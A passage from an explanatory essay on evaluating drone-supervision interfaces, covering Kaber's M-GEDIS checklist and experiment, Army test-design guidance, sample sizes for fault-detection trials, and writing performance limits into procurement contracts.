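Testing with crews is expensive, so a buyer may want to compare designs with published guidelines first and reject the poor ones. David Kaber helped to develop M-GEDIS, a tool for this comparison. Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* describes the tool's nine worksheets, which contain about 300 criteria for drone interfaces. An analyst watches videos of people using the interface and marks each criterion as met or not met, which takes a novice about two and a half hours. The tool then calculates the percentage of criteria not met.

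Earlier researchers had suggested that a display meeting 80% of the guidelines needs no further revision. But with 300 criteria, such a display could still fail 60. If the criteria were spread evenly over the nine worksheets, it could fail every criterion for alarms and still pass easily. The percentage is a weighted total with equal weights, and like other weighted totals it can hide failure in one area behind good results in the rest.

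Kaber also points out that some guidelines contradict each other, for instance on which controls belong in the operator's main field of view, so a designer who follows one loses a point on another. A few lost points hardly affect the score, but the choice may matter a great deal to the operator. For the depot, a tester could settle such a conflict by asking which control the operator needs within the 12 seconds before a launch becomes irreversible. That test would put the cancel button, rather than the map settings, in the main field of view.

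The worksheets are organised by parts of the interface, such as maps and alarms, rather than by effects on people, so a buyer can't get a workload or awareness score from them. Kaber notes that little data exists on how much each guideline affects workload or awareness.

He tested three versions of a drone interface on 48 people. The baseline resembled existing software. The enhanced version highlighted abnormal readings, colour-coded alarms by priority and added tools for measuring positions and distances. The degraded version removed features, including the normal range for each reading. Three experts judged how many of a standard set of usability rules each version satisfied. The table shows their judgements and how well people performed with each version.

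| Result | Enhanced | Baseline | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability rules satisfied | 100% | 67% | 22% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 37 | 44 | 49 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Warnings detected | 95.1% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Seconds to detect a warning | 4.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

The enhanced version both lowered workload and improved people's knowledge. The degraded version made people miss more warnings and know less, but their workload and detection time were not significantly worse than with the baseline. Testers who measured only workload and detection time could have approved removing features that people needed.

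The knowledge scores should be interpreted with some caution. Several questions were about the flight, such as the drone's current speed, but one was about how many "Delete" options a menu contained. Someone could get that wrong and still fully understand the mission. The enhanced version also saved users some work by reading positions automatically, so its benefits did not come only from a clearer display.

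*Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang's 2017 dissertation under Kaber, found that the tool's scores helped to predict workload across an enhanced, a baseline and a degraded interface. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the researchers had deliberately made one interface good and another bad. Buyers more often have to choose between two competent designs with different strengths, such as B and C. A checklist is useful for finding defects before a test with crews, but it cannot replace that test.

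### What a sound test needs

The Army's Future Vertical Lift programme is developing new helicopters whose pilots will also direct small drones. The Army commissioned a study of how to test the technology meant to help these pilots. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends realistic scenarios that include difficult situations and "edge cases", circumstances at the limits of what the system can handle. It also advises testers to work out which questions a test has to answer before choosing its scenarios and measures.

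Test participants should resemble the crews who will use the system and have the same training. Kaber chose people who had never supervised drones, so that old habits would not interfere, and trained them until they could do every task and answer every question. That was sensible for comparing displays, but a test with such participants cannot show how an experienced crew will behave. Giving test crews far more training than ordinary crews will get would be just as misleading.

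At least some trials should last as long as real missions. Kaber's missions lasted 5.5 or 8.5 minutes, which is long enough to compare how fast people read a display but too short to show whether they are still reading it after four hours. If the depot's crews will work eight-hour watches, some of the faults should occur near the end of a watch.

Crews should not know whether a fault will occur, when it will occur or what it will be. Testers can include missions without faults so that crews don't expect one every time. A crew's response to its first fault is the most valuable result, and testers should report it separately from responses to later faults.

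Testers also need several measures of each criterion. Roth and colleagues recommend combining results, records of how people reached them, self-assessments and physiological signals. For awareness at the depot, testers could combine SAGAT with eye tracking. Before testing, they should choose which measure will determine the purchase, so that suppliers can't simply pick the one on which they did best.

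A design that passes every test by itself can still fail in the cockpit, where pilots use it alongside other aids. If a route planner, a threat display and a drone interface each took up 30% of a pilot's time, any one of them would leave plenty to spare, but all three would take up 90%. The aids may also give conflicting advice, as when the route planner sends the helicopter towards an area that the threat display marks as dangerous. Roth and colleagues therefore encourage the Army to develop methods for testing such aids together.

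### How many trials are enough

If design B's score of 85% means that operators corrected 17 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so B's true rate may well be below the 80% floor. If operators corrected 170 of 200 faults instead, the rate would still be 85%, but testers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was above 80%. That assumes the results for each fault are independent. They aren't if ten crews face 20 faults each, because a crew that misunderstands the display may make the same mistake every time.

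Rare failures are even harder to test for. If the software mislabels a friendly aircraft in one mission out of 100, testers need 299 missions to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. After 30 missions without an error, the true rate could still be almost one in ten.

Testers can run the software through thousands of simulated missions without a crew, record its mistakes, and then plant those mistakes in missions with crews. This lets them see how crews respond to rare errors without waiting for the errors to occur. It can't reveal errors that the simulation leaves out, such as those caused by an enemy's new method of jamming.

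### Putting the limits in the contract

A standard has little effect if the contract does not include it. *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's long-standing policies on human factors often fail to reach its software contracts. When the request for bids doesn't mention human factors work and price decides the winner, a company that pays for that work is at a disadvantage. Ratanaphruks also cites earlier research showing that programmes often do not have to make human systems integration a key performance parameter, one of the critical measures of whether a system meets military needs.

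The buyer can require the contractor to do specific work on human systems integration. SAE6906A, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE (2023), sets out what a contractor should do and numbers each requirement so that buyers can select those that suit their project. But a contractor could meet every requirement and still deliver design A, so the contract also needs limits on the results.

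The table shows how the depot's buyer might write them. The limits are invented, and a real buyer would have to derive them from the mission.

| Criterion | Limit | How testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Situational control | Crews correct at least 80% of wrong labels before launch and cancel no more than 5% of correct launches | Planted errors in simulated attacks |
| Situation awareness | At least 90% of operators know what the system will do if they do nothing | A question during an unannounced freeze |
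| Cognitive workload | The weighted NASA-TLX score is no higher than 60 in the busiest ten minutes | Ratings straight after those ten minutes, with logs showing that operators checked every aircraft |

The limit on needless cancellations and the logs are there to catch crews who cancel everything or stop checking some of the aircraft.

The contract should also require a new test when the software changes. If a supplier updates the drones overnight, as Shield AI expects to do, results from last month's version may no longer apply. A full test after every update would be impractical, but repeating a small set of planted errors with a few crews who haven't seen them could show whether crews now correct far fewer faults.
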